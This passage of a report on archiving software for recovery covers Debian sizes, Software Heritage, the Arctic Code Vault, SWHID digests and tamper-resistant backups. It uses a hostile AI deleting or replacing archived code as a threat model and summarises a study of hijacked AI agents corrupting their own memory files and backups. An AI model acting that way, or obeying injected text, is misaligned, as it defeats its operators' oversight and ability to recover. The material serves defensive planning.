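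Building software with the clock set forward finds date-related faults early. In Debian's *MBF* (2024), a message announcing a batch of bug reports, a developer describes building the future Debian 13 with the date set to June 2028, the estimated end of its support. The developer first had to remove the programs that correct the clock automatically. About 50 packages failed to build. An archive may stay closed for much longer than Debian supports a release, so a date 15 or 20 years ahead would be better.

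During a recovery, the simplest way to build old software is often to set the computer's clock back. Guix's developers rebuilt software from 2019 on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that imitated a processor from that time and whose clock started in January 2020. Even then, one version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, would not build because some of its test certificates were not valid until April 2020. The record for each package should therefore include a date on which it is known to build.

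Debian's package lists can expire as well. The installer program rejects expired lists with the message "Release file expired" unless the user tells it to ignore the date, according to the instructions for Debian's snapshot service. The check helps stop an attacker from passing off old, flawed packages as current ones. People should switch it off only for an archive whose digests they have already compared.

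### Why to keep both source and binaries

People who have only binaries can install a working system immediately, but they can't practically repair a flaw in it or adapt it to a different kind of processor. Source code alone would eventually let them make those repairs and changes, but not on the first day, because they would have no working compiler.

Archiving prebuilt binaries can save a lot of time. One of Guix's two build servers keeps them for only about two years. Once the binaries for the 2019 release were gone, anyone who wanted that release faced hours or days of compiling, and then expired certificates stopped the build.

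If an archive holds both source code and binaries, people can also compile the source and compare the result with the stored binary. Nanni and colleagues found that 94% of the apps they managed to rebuild were identical to the originals, and Malka and colleagues found between 69% and 91% for Nix packages, depending on the snapshot. A mismatch usually has a harmless cause, such as a build date inside the file, but investigating each one takes time.

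If a binary rebuilt from source matches the stored one, then the stored binary came from that source, unless a corrupted compiler produced both binaries. People can rule out a corrupted compiler by rebuilding the compiler in stages, starting from a program small enough to check by hand.

### Proprietary software

Much of the software that hospitals, utilities and factories run belongs to companies that don't publish its source code. Even a perfect archived copy of such a program may not start.

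The usual obstacle is activation, in which a program must get approval from its maker's server before it will run. Some makers let customers run the server themselves, but the customer may still depend on the maker. Microsoft's Key Management Service, for example, activates Windows from a server inside the organisation, but Microsoft must first activate that server. The server won't activate any desktop until 25 machines have requested activation, so a team rebuilding its first five desktops couldn't use it. Each machine must also renew its activation at least every 180 days.

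Buyers have the most influence before they sign the contract. They should ask for a licence that never expires, activation from a file or a plug-in key, and written permission to keep archive copies. Some licences work only on the computer that first used them, so the spare machines need licences too. The closure test should include all of this software, because a program that runs offline today may try to contact its maker after 30 days. Licence terms cannot help with devices that depend on a vendor's servers for everyday work.

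Source escrow is a partial solution. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, normally including the vendor's bankruptcy or failure to support the product. A worldwide compromise of computers might not qualify, and even if it did, the customer would have to reach the escrow agent and trust the agent's storage. The deposit may also be out of date, or lack the compiler and libraries the vendor used. To serve a recovery archive, an escrow agreement would need to name such a compromise as a reason for release, require offline storage, and have someone build the product from each new deposit on a disconnected machine. Most vendors would charge for these terms, and some would refuse them.

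Firmware is even harder to archive, because manufacturers seldom publish its source and some offer even the finished images only to customers with a support contract. An archivist should download every version while the contract lasts, because old versions can disappear from the vendor's site. People can also use a chip programmer to copy the firmware out of a new device before anyone connects it to a network. They can later restore that copy or compare the device's firmware against it, but they still can't tell whether the original was harmless. This is a good reason to prefer the few models that can run open-source firmware when there is a choice of equipment.

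### Three sizes of archive

The software takes up little space. In the table, "amd64" is Debian's name for ordinary 64-bit PCs, and an "allowance" is a rough guess where no published figure exists.

| Tier | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | Debian installation images for one type of processor | 15 GB |
| | Source of the kernel, compilers and basic tools | 10 GB (allowance) |
| | Debian's firmware files | 2 GB |
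| | Other firmware and flashing tools | 5 GB (allowance) |
| | Manuals, datasheets and configuration records | 10 GB (allowance) |
| | English Wikipedia without pictures | 43 GB |
| | Total | 85 GB |
| Full distribution | Debian 13: all source code | 114 GB |
| | Debian 13: packages that suit any processor | 74 GB |
| | Debian 13: packages for amd64 | 52 GB |
| | Other firmware, flashing tools, manuals and records | 15 GB (allowance) |
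| | English Wikipedia with pictures | 119 GB |
| | Total | 374 GB |
| Broad mirror | Debian's whole current archive | 5.6 TB |
| | Or every Debian package version since 2005 | 172 TB (October 2024) |

The minimal set fits on one 100 GB Blu-ray disc, or on four 25 GB discs if someone splits the Wikipedia file. The 15 GB figure for installation images comes from Debian's *Mirror Size*, and the size of the text-only Wikipedia comes from a forum post by GalacticStone (2025), *Kiwix updated the English version of Wikipedia .ZIM files*.

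People could use these discs to set up trusted PCs, compile small programs, make installation discs for other machines and run a modest office network with file sharing and a database. They probably couldn't rebuild the whole operating system from source. The installation images hold only about an eighth of Debian's PC packages by size, so the archivist has to check that they include the chosen programs and all their dependencies. This tier is small enough that many people could keep a copy and one team could test all of it.

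The full distribution fits on a single 500 GB drive. Its Debian software takes up 240 GB, including firmware files, according to the June 2025 table. People could use the distribution to set up almost any service that free software can provide, such as mail, web, telephone and hospital record systems, and they could change and recompile any part of it. They could not restart a factory whose controllers need the manufacturer's software unless someone had added that software separately. Support for the ARM processors found in many small computers and some servers would add about 47 GB.

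Each extra dated layer takes up about as much space again. For software from before 2023, the natural choice is Debian 11, listed at 184 GB in the same table. But the current copy of Debian 11 contains later updates, so the archivist would have to take the December 2022 version from the snapshot service, which records the Debian archive several times a day. Those files would count as old copies only if they matched digests recorded at the time. Old encyclopaedias would need the same check. According to Kiwix, people still share its English Wikipedia files from December 2021 (93 GB) and May 2022 (95 GB).

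A broad mirror would let people use many more kinds of surviving hardware, since Debian's current archive covers eleven processor types. The snapshot service's collection would also let them go back to the exact software version an old machine needs. Storing that collection takes a large server. The service's main one has 24 drives of 20 TB each, and the collection grew from about 135 TB in September 2022 to 172 TB two years later, so it is probably above 200 TB by now.

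Even the size of the current archive is uncertain. *Mirror Size*, which Debian updates daily, gives 5,569 GB, while the June 2025 table gives about 1,700 GB. Growth can't explain the gap, because the daily page lists less source code, 118 GB against 313 GB. The two must count differently, so anyone planning a mirror should measure a trial copy before buying disks.

The full distribution is the best choice for most organisations, which should also extract the minimal set from it and copy that widely. A broad mirror makes sense for a national library or a large company. No team could run the closure test on all of it, so its keepers should treat it as a place to look for missing pieces and test each piece before using it.

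## What Software Heritage and the GitHub Arctic Code Vault hold

Two collections already hold far more source code than a recovery seed needs. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, keeps the code and development history of hundreds of millions of projects on servers. The Arctic Code Vault is a snapshot of GitHub's active public projects taken on 2 February 2020. GitHub keeps it on film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago.

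Both are preservation archives, and their creators did not plan for an attacker who might still be active. Someone building a seed can use the four tests to judge how much of the work those creators have already done.

### How Software Heritage collects code

Software Heritage gathers code automatically. Programs called listers fetch a list of projects from each hosting site or package store. Another program schedules visits to each project, and a loader downloads the project and converts it to a common format. Zacchiroli (2026), a co-founder of the archive, shows separate loaders for Git (the tool most programmers use to record changes), its rival Mercurial, and Debian and Python source packages. In *From Dependence to Resilience*, Di Cosmo (2026), who directs the archive, counts more than 5,000 platforms among its sources.

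Much of this code is duplicated. According to Software Heritage's *Data model*, this is mainly because programmers copy whole libraries into their own projects, projects move from one hosting site to another, and a new version usually changes only a few files. The archive therefore stores each distinct file once and records every place where the crawler found it.

By October 2026 the archive held about 30 billion source files, 23 billion directories and 6 billion commits, as Nesbitt reports in *Software Heritage Identifiers* (2026). A commit is a saved version of a project, with its author, date and a message describing the change. The material came from 445 million origins, the web addresses the crawler visits. Zacchiroli put the compressed files at about 2 PB (2,000 TB) in February, and Di Cosmo put total storage at about 3 PB in May. Even at 2 PB, a full copy would need a hundred 20 TB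 drives and be about 17,500 times the size of Debian 13's source code.

To check whether the archive holds important projects, Nesbitt searched it in September 2026 for about 9,800 packages, from roughly 7,000 repositories, that an index of open-source software rates as critical. The archive had the latest commit for 71.3% of these repositories, and 89.9% of the release versions that Nesbitt could match. Where the latest commit was missing, the archive nearly always had an older copy of the repository. In 46 cases the archive at first seemed to have nothing, but a closer search found archived content for every one.

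A missing recent commit matters less for a recovery seed than for most uses, because the seed's older layers need older versions. But the missing commit could fix a serious flaw. Nesbitt checked whether the code was present, which does not show that it would build.

### How one changed file alters every identifier above it

Git and Software Heritage both arrange code in a Merkle graph, a structure in which each item's digest depends on the digests of the items it contains. From the bottom up, the items are files, directories, commits, releases (commits that a project has labelled as a finished version) and snapshots. A snapshot records where all a repository's branches and release labels pointed when the crawler visited. Directories store the file names, according to *The Software Heritage Graph Dataset* (2020), so a renamed copy still counts as the same file.

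In an example from Git's manual, the file test.txt contains "version 1", and its digest begins with 83baae. When a programmer changes the text to "version 2", the digest becomes a completely different number that begins with 1f7a7a. Suppose the project also has a README file that stays the same. The letters in the table stand for the other digests.

| Item | What its digest covers | Before | After |
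|---|---|---|---|
| README | Its own text | R | R |
| test.txt | Its own text | 83baae… | 1f7a7a… |
| Directory | The names and digests of both files | D1 | D2 |
| Commit | The directory's digest, the previous commit's digest, the author, date and message | C1 | C2 |
| Snapshot | The name of each branch and the digest of its latest commit | S1 | S2 |

The README's digest stays the same. The directory's digest changes because it depends on the digest of test.txt, and this changes the commit's digest and then the snapshot's.

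An attacker might instead alter test.txt in a commit from years ago. That would change the commit's digest and, because each commit includes the digest of the one before it, the digest of every later commit. The snapshot's digest would also change, whichever file the attacker altered, so someone who had written it down before the attack would find a mismatch. With a list of the original digests, they could then follow the mismatches down to the altered file without reading all the others.

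Software Heritage turns each digest into a SoftWare Hash IDentifier, or SWHID, by putting a version number and a type in front of it. In a sample from Software Heritage, the Linux kernel file fork.c has the identifier swh:1:cnt:2e391c754ae730bd2d8520c2ab497c403220c6e3, where "cnt" stands for the content of a file. The format became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, on 23 April 2025, according to SWHID's *International Standard for Software Artifact Identification*.

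Anyone who has the files can compute a SWHID offline with a small program, without registering it, and everyone will get the same result. An archivist could print a one-line SWHID for each project and later use it to check that project's entire recorded history. The check should use the files themselves, because when someone requests a directory, Software Heritage's servers pack a new archive file. Its digest will usually differ from that of the file the project originally published, even if the contents are the same.

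SWHIDs don't prove when software was written. A commit includes a date, but it comes from the programmer's own computer, where anyone can set the clock to any time. Software Heritage's records of when and where its crawler saw each item are better evidence. Someone assembling a layer from before 2023 could use them to show that a file existed by then. But no SWHID covers these records, so an attacker who could write to the database could forge one.

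These records are therefore strong evidence only if somebody took a copy offline at the time. Software Heritage publishes the graph and the crawl dates as a dataset, without the files. Software Heritage (2026) reports that in 2025 its engineers worked with the universities of Pisa and Milan to compress 78 TB of raw data into a 3 TB research dataset. That would fit on one drive. An archivist should check that the chosen version includes the crawl dates, and store a copy offline every year.

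### The main copies and the mirrors

Software Heritage adds new code first to its main copy at Rocquencourt, near Paris. A second copy is in the West Europe region of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The same Inria team runs both, according to Software Heritage's *Archive copies*, so an attacker who took over that team's accounts could probably reach both. The Azure database also automatically replays the main database's log of changes, including deletions.

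Mirrors are more independent because each is a full copy that another organisation runs on its own machines. In February 2026, Software Heritage (2026) named two operating mirrors, one at ENEA, an Italian public research agency with a centre in Bologna, and one at GRNET, which runs the Greek research network. These were still the only two on Software Heritage's *Mirrors* list in June. The University of Duisburg-Essen was finishing a German mirror early in the year, and IMDEA Software (2026), a research institute in Madrid, signed an agreement in January to set up a Spanish one.

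Mirrors are only partly independent of the main archive. Each gets its content from an online feed of everything the main archive adds, according to Software Heritage's *Mirror Operations*. Operators may use their own software, but the documentation is written for Software Heritage's, and those who follow it will probably share its flaws. An attacker who found a serious flaw could exploit it in several countries at once.

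### Why deletions stop at the mirrors

Software Heritage's crawler collects whatever is public, including pirated material and people's private details, and the team removes items when it judges a complaint to be legitimate. According to Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, a removal does not pass automatically to the mirrors. Operators of online mirrors should hide the material as soon as possible without deleting it, then review the reasons and either delete it, if they agree, or make it available again.

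The policy exists because each country has its own laws. GitHub, for instance, once took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, which Software Heritage would not have done. The policy also helps against an attacker.

Suppose a hostile AI has taken over the main archive and wants to force rebuilders to use a tampered later version of a compiler. It deletes the clean 2022 source at Rocquencourt, and the deletion carries over to the Azure database. Under the mirror policy, the files stay on disk in Italy and Greece until a person at each mirror decides to delete them, and a request to erase an ordinary compiler should look very odd. If mirrors copied deletions automatically, the same command would remove those files too.

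The policy only ensures that an attacker needs more than control of the main archive. The attacker could still forge a plausible complaint, perhaps that a file contained somebody's home address, or send thousands of complaints until the reviewers stopped reading carefully. A forged complaint could also get clean software hidden for days when people urgently needed it. The attacker could also break into the mirrors, since they are online.

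Mirrors still handle removals manually because Software Heritage has not finished the tools for them. It emails the mirrors a list of origins and its reasons, and operators run a removal command themselves. This manual step is an advantage for recovery. The planned feed would notify mirrors of removals as soon as possible, and any software that automates the process should be able to hide files but not delete them.

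The policy covers only deletions. An attacker with control of the main archive could publish a malicious new version of a project, and the mirrors would collect it. The attacker could not replace an old file without changing its digest, but anyone who asked for "the latest version" would get the malicious one. Nesbitt's tool for downloading projects from the archive fetches the most recent snapshot when given a project's web address, but fetches the same bytes every time when given a snapshot's SWHID. Archivists should therefore record the SWHIDs they want now, before an attack, and never rely on web addresses alone.

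Before Software Heritage removes anything, it also saves the material in an encrypted bundle that several key holders must open together, as its *Recovery bundles* explains. This helps if somebody deletes the wrong project. It would do little against an intruder, because the developers assume that anyone able to tamper with the bundles could delete from the database directly.

### What Software Heritage lacks

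Software Heritage collects source code, including that of compilers and operating systems. It holds no ready-to-run programs, apart from an occasional binary that programmers left among their source files. Rebuilders would have to find a working compiler elsewhere, along with firmware, Windows and the manufacturers' software for industrial equipment.

Nobody screens the code for malicious content either. The archive is designed to preserve code as the crawler found it, and the code from its 445 million origins certainly includes malware. If an intruder had altered a project on GitHub before the crawler arrived, the archive would preserve the altered version and give it a valid SWHID.

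All the copies are online, so getting code out depends on a working network. A user requests a project, waits while the servers assemble it (several minutes for a large one, in Nesbitt's experience) and downloads it. This works well in normal times. Guix, the package manager whose developers rebuilt software from 2019, has used Software Heritage as a fallback since that year, so that a build can continue when the original site has disappeared. After a worldwide compromise, somebody might have to take an empty disk to a data centre and copy files from servers that might also be compromised. Setting up a new mirror would be even harder, because a complete one consists of dozens of connected services.

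The identifiers also have a weakness because they use SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017 researchers produced a collision, two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. To exploit this, an attacker has to prepare both files in advance, get the harmless one into the archive, and swap in the harmful one later. There is no known practical way to make a new file that matches the SHA-1 digest of one somebody else has already written, so an attacker couldn't use the published collision method to replace an honest programmer's file from 2015.

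Programs that compute SWHIDs check files for signs of the known collision methods and don't assign identifiers to files that show them. Zacchiroli (2026), in *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, acknowledges that this is only a partial solution, because those files are left without identifiers, and writes that a version with a stronger hash function is needed. The likely choice is SHA-256, whose digests are 64 characters long instead of SHA-1's 40. In March 2026, Di Cosmo (2026) reported in *SWHID v2 exploration* that SHA-256 had broad support, though some questions about speed remained open. Git is also changing slowly. According to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*, it still used SHA-1 by default in September 2026, and GitHub did not accept SHA-256 repositories.

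Software Heritage already records a SHA-256 digest for each file, and another from a hash function called BLAKE2s, according to its *Relational schema*. It does not record these for directories or commits, so anyone who copies a project into a seed should compute a SHA-256 digest of the whole package and store it beside the SWHID.

Another reason to rely on digests is that, unlike digital signatures, they don't depend on public-key cryptography. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on, while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding the details. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, understands the discovery to affect at least one widely used public-key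 system. If attackers learn to forge the signatures on old releases, a digest that somebody wrote down in 2022 will still be good evidence.

### What went into the Arctic Code Vault

GitHub did not copy everything it had. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, a public repository went in if it met at least one of these conditions on 2 February 2020:

- Somebody had made a commit since 13 November 2019, when GitHub announced the project.
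- It had at least one star (a user's mark of interest) and a commit from the past year.
- It had at least 250 stars, however long it had been inactive.

GitHub saved only the latest version of each repository's default branch, which is normally the main line of development, without its earlier history. For repositories with fewer than 250 stars, it also left out binary files larger than 100 KB. It packed the remaining files from each repository into a single TAR file, a common format for combining many files into one.

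For a rebuilder, an older release can be more useful than the latest code. Linux 5.5 came out on 26 January 2020 and the first test version of 5.6 on 9 February, so a copy of the main kernel repository from 2 February dates from the middle of the two weeks when developers were merging thousands of changes. Nobody released or tested that exact code as a finished kernel. The vault has no version history, so people couldn't go back a week to the 5.5 release. They might get a working kernel from the copy after some repairs, but the release would be a much better starting point.

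The vault may also lack some of the dependencies a program needs. GitHub's *FAQ* says that a project's dependencies will be in the vault if they are open-source projects on GitHub. Otherwise the project's owners had to add them to their own repository or put a copy on GitHub. The vault holds the 2 February version of each dependency, which may not be the one a program needs. A small project could also fail to build because its repository contained a binary over the 100 KB limit. Compilers are normally distributed as separate downloads, outside the source tree that GitHub copied, so the vault has little that people could run straight away.

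The vault's great strength is its age, because no AI could have planted anything in this code in February 2020. GitHub put the film in the mine on 8 July that year, and says in its FAQ that it cannot remove data already stored there. To alter the film, a hostile AI would need someone to go into the mine and replace a reel. The snapshot can still contain backdoors that people had written by then, and like Software Heritage, it contains whatever malware was public at the time.

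### Film, guides and the number of reels

Piql, a Norwegian long-term storage company, wrote the 21 TB of data on 186 reels of film, or about 113 GB a reel. According to GitHub, most of the data is compressed and encoded as QR codes. Every reel also has an index and a guide, in ordinary writing and in five languages, that explain how to recover the data.

GitHub gives the number of reels as 186 in some places and 188 in others, but the amount of code is the same either way. The figure of 186 dates from the 2020 deposit. The figure of 188 appears in GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, which announced that the Tech Tree had been added to the vault about two years later. The two extra reels probably hold the Tech Tree, though GitHub doesn't explain the difference, and its announcement loosely describes all 188 as holding the 2020 snapshot.

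The Tech Tree is a small library about computing for readers who may know nothing of it. It covers software, processors, electronics and the older technologies they depend on, mostly in readable pages instead of encoded data. People could read these pages, like the guide on every reel, with a magnifier and a lamp. The library also includes the text of Wikipedia in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish, and everything on Stack Overflow at the time, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. But GitHub chose the works for distant descendants, and they are far less specific than what a technician would need to restart a hospital network this week.

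GitHub also made a smaller selection of 17,000 repositories, the "Greatest Hits", which it describes as the most popular and most depended-upon projects plus a random sample of about 5,000 others. There are four sets of two reels each, held at the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, Stanford's libraries in California and GitHub's headquarters. These sets would be more useful in a recovery than the main vault because they probably include most of the widely used tools that were on GitHub, and a team in England or Egypt could drive to one.

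### Reading the film back

Someone who wanted a particular project from the main vault would need several things, roughly in this order:

1. Permission to enter and a way of getting to Svalbard. The public has no access to the stored code.
2. The number of the right reel. GitHub promised to explain on its website how people could find their projects, but the website may be down or untrustworthy by then. Somebody should print the list of projects and reels now.
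3. A scanner that can photograph the film in enough detail. The most likely place to find one is Piql, which is on the Norwegian mainland.
4. A trusted computer, with a program that turns the pictures into data and decompresses them.
5. Compilers and libraries to build the project, most of them from elsewhere.

A reel holds too much data to decode by hand. The largest standard QR code holds just under 3 KB, so a reel's 113 GB would fill about 38 million of them. Whatever the exact format on the film, people would need a computer they already trust to decode it. A recovery seed that draws on the vault must therefore already contain the decoding program and its source.

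Reading the reels could also be slow. If one scanner could read a reel a day, which is a guess, the whole collection would take about six months. Finding a single project should be much quicker if somebody knows which reel it is on.

GitHub has described how Piql wrote the reels, flew them to Svalbard and put them in the mine, but it has not reported a full read-back, which would mean scanning all 186 reels and comparing the results with digests from 2020. The readable guide on the film is promising, but nobody is known to have followed it from start to finish. In a smaller but still informative test, an independent team could borrow a Greatest Hits reel, restore one program using only the guide, and try to compile it.

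GitHub has probably not taken another snapshot since 2020. It said it planned to review the project every five years and might then take another, so the first review was due in 2025. In November 2025, its FAQ still mentioned only the 2020 snapshot. A newer snapshot would have been a useful addition to the old film.

### Using both in a recovery seed

Software Heritage is easy to search and has the full history, but an attacker might have altered it. The film is hard to read, but nobody can have changed it over a network, so people could use it to check the online archive. They would unpack a project from a reel, remove the list of contributors that GitHub added, compute the directory's SWHID, and look it up in Software Heritage. If the SWHID is there, the two copies agree. Where GitHub had dropped large binaries, the directories would not match, but people could still compare the remaining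 files one at a time.

This check would be most useful before an attack, when scanners, flights and staff are available. A library with a Greatest Hits set could have Piql read it once, compute the SWHIDs, and publish them on paper. Rebuilders would then have trustworthy identifiers for thousands of important projects as they stood in 2020, without needing access to the film.

Software Heritage, used now, is the better source for the seed. An archivist can look up the release versions that the seed needs, download them by SWHID, add the compilers and libraries, and make a cold copy of everything. That offline copy will not depend on the servers in France surviving. The table rates the two archives without this extra work.

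| Test | Software Heritage | Arctic Code Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Could the attacker have altered it? | Possibly. All copies are online and one team runs the two main ones. Mirrors keep deleted files until their own operators agree to remove them. | Very unlikely. The film has been in the mine since July 2020, and changing it would take a person on site. |
| Is it complete? | No. It has most important source code, with history, but almost no programs that are ready to run and no systematic collection of firmware. | No. It has one version of each project, which may not be a release, and some dependencies and binaries are missing. |
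| Can it be checked? | Mostly. Anyone can recompute a SWHID and compare it with one written down earlier, though SHA-1 is ageing. Nobody has screened the code for malicious content. | Partly. People can compare files and many directories with Software Heritage once they have read the film. Nobody has screened this code either. |
| Can it be used? | Easily while networks work. Without them, people would have to extract what they need from 2 to 3 PB of storage. | Slowly. It takes travel, a film scanner and a trusted computer, and GitHub has reported no full read-back. |

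## Keeping backups and golden images beyond an attacker's reach

Nobody can alter the film in the Svalbard mine over a network. Most backups lack that protection, because a computer has to write new data to them and an attacker may control that computer. If an archivist copied a recovery seed onto an ordinary backup server, the seed's survival there would depend on whatever stops an intruder from deleting the server's backups.

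### How often attackers go for the backups

Most of the evidence on attacks against backups comes from ransomware cases, since gangs earn more when victims can't restore their own files. Kutscher reports that in 2025 gangs deliberately destroyed their victims' means of recovery as well as encrypting data. They attacked backup servers, account systems and the software that runs virtual machines, and deleted backups from cloud storage. Kutscher doesn't estimate how often this happened.

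In a survey of 2,974 ransomware victims, attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, according to Bocada's *In A Ransomware Attack, Your Backups Are The Target*, so just over half of all victims had their backups compromised. Halcyon's *Data Backups Targeted in 94% of Ransomware Attacks* (2024) adds that 67% of victims with compromised backups paid the ransom, against 36% of those whose backups were safe. The figures are almost certainly from Sophos, because its *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) lists a 2024 survey with the same number of victims. Sophos sells security software, and Bocada and Halcyon also sell products in this field.

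The University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* describes an analysis by Tom Meurs and colleagues of 481 ransomware attacks recorded by the Dutch police and an incident-response firm. Organisations with recoverable backups were 27 times less likely to pay the ransom, the university reports, though some of that difference may reflect better preparation in general. NL Digital Government reports that 58% of the victims in another set of Dutch cases had no backup at all.

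Recent surveys differ on whether recovery is improving. Sophos found that 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier. But in a survey by the research firm Omdia and Object First, which promotes its own kind of backup storage, only 39% of victims recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57% (Lagonsin, 2026, *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens*). Both could be right, because a company that restores only a few folders from a backup has still used its backups.

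Criminals usually want a payment and can move on to an easier victim. A hostile AI trying to prevent recovery would have more reason to keep searching until it found every copy, so 57% is probably too low a success rate to plan for.

### What enforces each protection

Every protection depends on some program, machine or person to enforce it. An attacker who controls the enforcer doesn't have to defeat the protection.

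| Protection | What enforces it | What an attacker would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | The operating system | An administrator account, or a flaw in the operating system |
| Separate administrator account | The backup server's login system | That account, the backup software or the administrator's laptop |
| Cloud lock with an override | The provider's software | A user with the override permission |
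| Cloud lock without an override | The provider's software | The owner's power to close the account, or the provider's own systems |
| Lock on an organisation's own storage server | The server's software and clock | The clock, the storage firmware or the system underneath |
| Write-once tape | The tape drive's firmware | That firmware, while the tape is in a drive |
| Media removed from the drive | Physical distance | The person with the key, or the next machine that reads the media |

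### Permissions and accounts in the KAUST experiment

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), Chen, Denis and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia tested the first two protections against an AI agent.

Chen and colleagues studied agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files, which the agents update as they work. Someone who plants hostile text in a document can sometimes make an agent that reads it corrupt those files. The study assumed that such an attack had already taken over the agent and examined what Linux could still do about it.

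They began with permissions. They made the agent's memory file read-only, then tried six ways of changing it from the agent's own user account:

- overwriting the file
- adding to the end of it
- cutting it short
- renaming another file over it
- deleting it
- restoring the permission to write, then overwriting it

When the agent's user owned the file, the last three worked. When the system administrator's account owned it, renaming and deletion still worked, because Linux treats them as changes to the folder, which the agent could write to. Three stricter controls stopped all six: a flag that marks the file as unchangeable, and the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock. They also blocked an update that the operator had approved. This is a serious drawback for a working agent but hardly matters for an archive whose files should never change.

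The backup experiment started with the files left by a work session. The researchers made a backup, added one legitimate change, corrupted the files and then tried to restore them. They kept the backup either in storage that the agent couldn't write to or in storage owned by the agent's user account. In half the cases, the attack also destroyed any backups it could reach.

| Backup storage | Attack on the files only | Attack on the files and the backups |
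|---|---|---|
| Protected from the agent's user | Restored | Restored |
| Writable by the agent's user | Restored | Backup lost, restoration failed |

The three successful restorations reproduced the backed-up files byte for byte, and the restored system passed a separate health check. Chen and colleagues then used several kinds of file operation to run eight more attacks on files that held memory, instructions and settings and had protected backups. Restoring from the backups reversed all eight attacks byte for byte.

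The experiment assumes that the attacker controls neither the kernel nor the backup system, which is a strong assumption to make about a hostile AI. On an unpatched machine, any of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI found would break it, and the protected backup would then be as easy to delete as the unprotected one. The experiment is good evidence that separation protects backups while it holds, but it doesn't show how long it would hold. It also tested only one simplified agent's own files, and restoring a whole hospital or factory system would be much harder.

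The researchers also left open how to choose a restore point. They knew which backup was clean because they had made it just before the attack. In practice, someone has to work out when the corruption began, and the detection tools the researchers tested would be unreliable for this. A tool that looks for changed files flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also 32 of 60 harmless sessions. The most selective tools flagged 3 of the harmless sessions, but could assess only 23 of the attacks.

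Choosing an older backup to be safe means losing more legitimate work. Every successful restoration in the main experiment also undid the one legitimate change. Over 236 ordinary sessions, the average number of stored items changed per session ranged from 0.15 for coding to 2.09 for system operations. A recovery seed largely avoids this loss because nobody does daily work in it.

Companies can apply the same separation to a whole network by giving the backup server its own administrator accounts. Many companies manage all their network accounts through Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory of users and permissions. Kutscher describes attackers exploiting mistakes in its settings to create new administrators, and recommends keeping backup systems out of the company's directory.

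Separate accounts fail if the administrator types both passwords on the same infected laptop. The backup program may also have a flaw. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) lists the backup program Veritas Backup Exec among the products that ransomware attackers exploited to break into networks in 2025.

### Retention locks

An immutable backup is a copy that the storage system protects from change or deletion for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes of this protection in Amazon's cloud.

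In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked file or change its lock. Amazon's web console automatically overrides the lock when these users delete a file, so an intruder with one of their logins might not notice it. In compliance mode, no user of the account can delete the file or shorten the lock, including the root user, who has full control of the account. A customer can remove the file early only by deleting the whole account.

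Compliance mode is the better choice for an archive, but it makes the account a target. The archive should have its own account, used for nothing else, with the login details on paper. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, suggests using more than one cloud provider in case an attack affects every account at one provider. A hostile AI inside the provider's systems could still change the software that enforces the lock, and no customer setting prevents that.

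Amazon also offers a legal hold, which has no end date. It is easier to undo than a lock, because any user with the right permission can remove it.

Ordinary locks on backups expire, so an attacker can wait and then delete the unlocked copies. A lock is useful against a hidden attacker only if it lasts longer than the attacker goes undetected. Suppose a company makes daily backups, locks each for 90 days, and discovers an intruder who arrived 200 days ago. The locks on all the clean backups from before the break-in have expired, so the intruder could have deleted them. The backups that are still locked were all made after the break-in.

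One of Amazon's options starts the countdown only when somebody releases a hold. If the countdown is three years, an intruder who releases the hold today still has to wait three years before deleting anything, and shortening the countdown doesn't bring the date forward. In Microsoft's cloud, customers can lengthen a locked retention policy up to five times but can't shorten or delete it, according to the company's *Configure immutability policies for containers*.

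Locks on an organisation's own storage server have further weaknesses. An intruder who can set the server's clock forward may be able to make the locks expire at once, so the archivist should choose a product with a separate clock that administrators can't move ahead. If the backup server is a virtual machine, its entire disk is a file on another computer, and whoever controls that computer can delete or encrypt the file despite the locks. Sadayappan and colleagues report that attackers targeted such systems in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant handled in 2025, up from 29% the year before. Altered firmware in the storage hardware could similarly bypass a lock.

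Many organisations have storage with locks but don't trust it completely. THE Journal's *Only Half of Ransomware-Compromised Data Will Be Recovered, According to Survey Report* (2024) reports an industry survey in which 85% of respondents used cloud storage capable of immutability. In the 2026 Omdia survey, 93% of technology leaders considered it critical that nobody, not even a highly privileged administrator, could alter their backups, but only 16% thought their own storage met that standard. Object First has an interest in making this gap look large, but the 85% and 16% figures are compatible because an administrator can override many locks.

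### Attacks that leave the locked copy intact

NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, covers several attacks that make a backup useless without deleting it.

An attacker can destroy the key to an encrypted backup, so NCSC suggests keeping a copy of the master key on paper in a safe. In case an attacker disables every account that has access, the customer and the provider can agree on a passphrase that the customer stores on paper and gives by telephone. If the system keeps a fixed number of backups, an attacker can quickly make corrupted ones until the system discards the last good one. NCSC advises keeping backups for a fixed time instead.

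Amazon's locks allow a similar trick, because they protect one version of a file but don't stop anyone from adding a newer one. An attacker could upload a malicious compiler under the old name, and anyone who asked for the file without specifying a version would get the malicious one. An ordinary deletion request reports success and hides the locked file without removing it, which could cause panic. The archivist should record each file's version number next to its digest.

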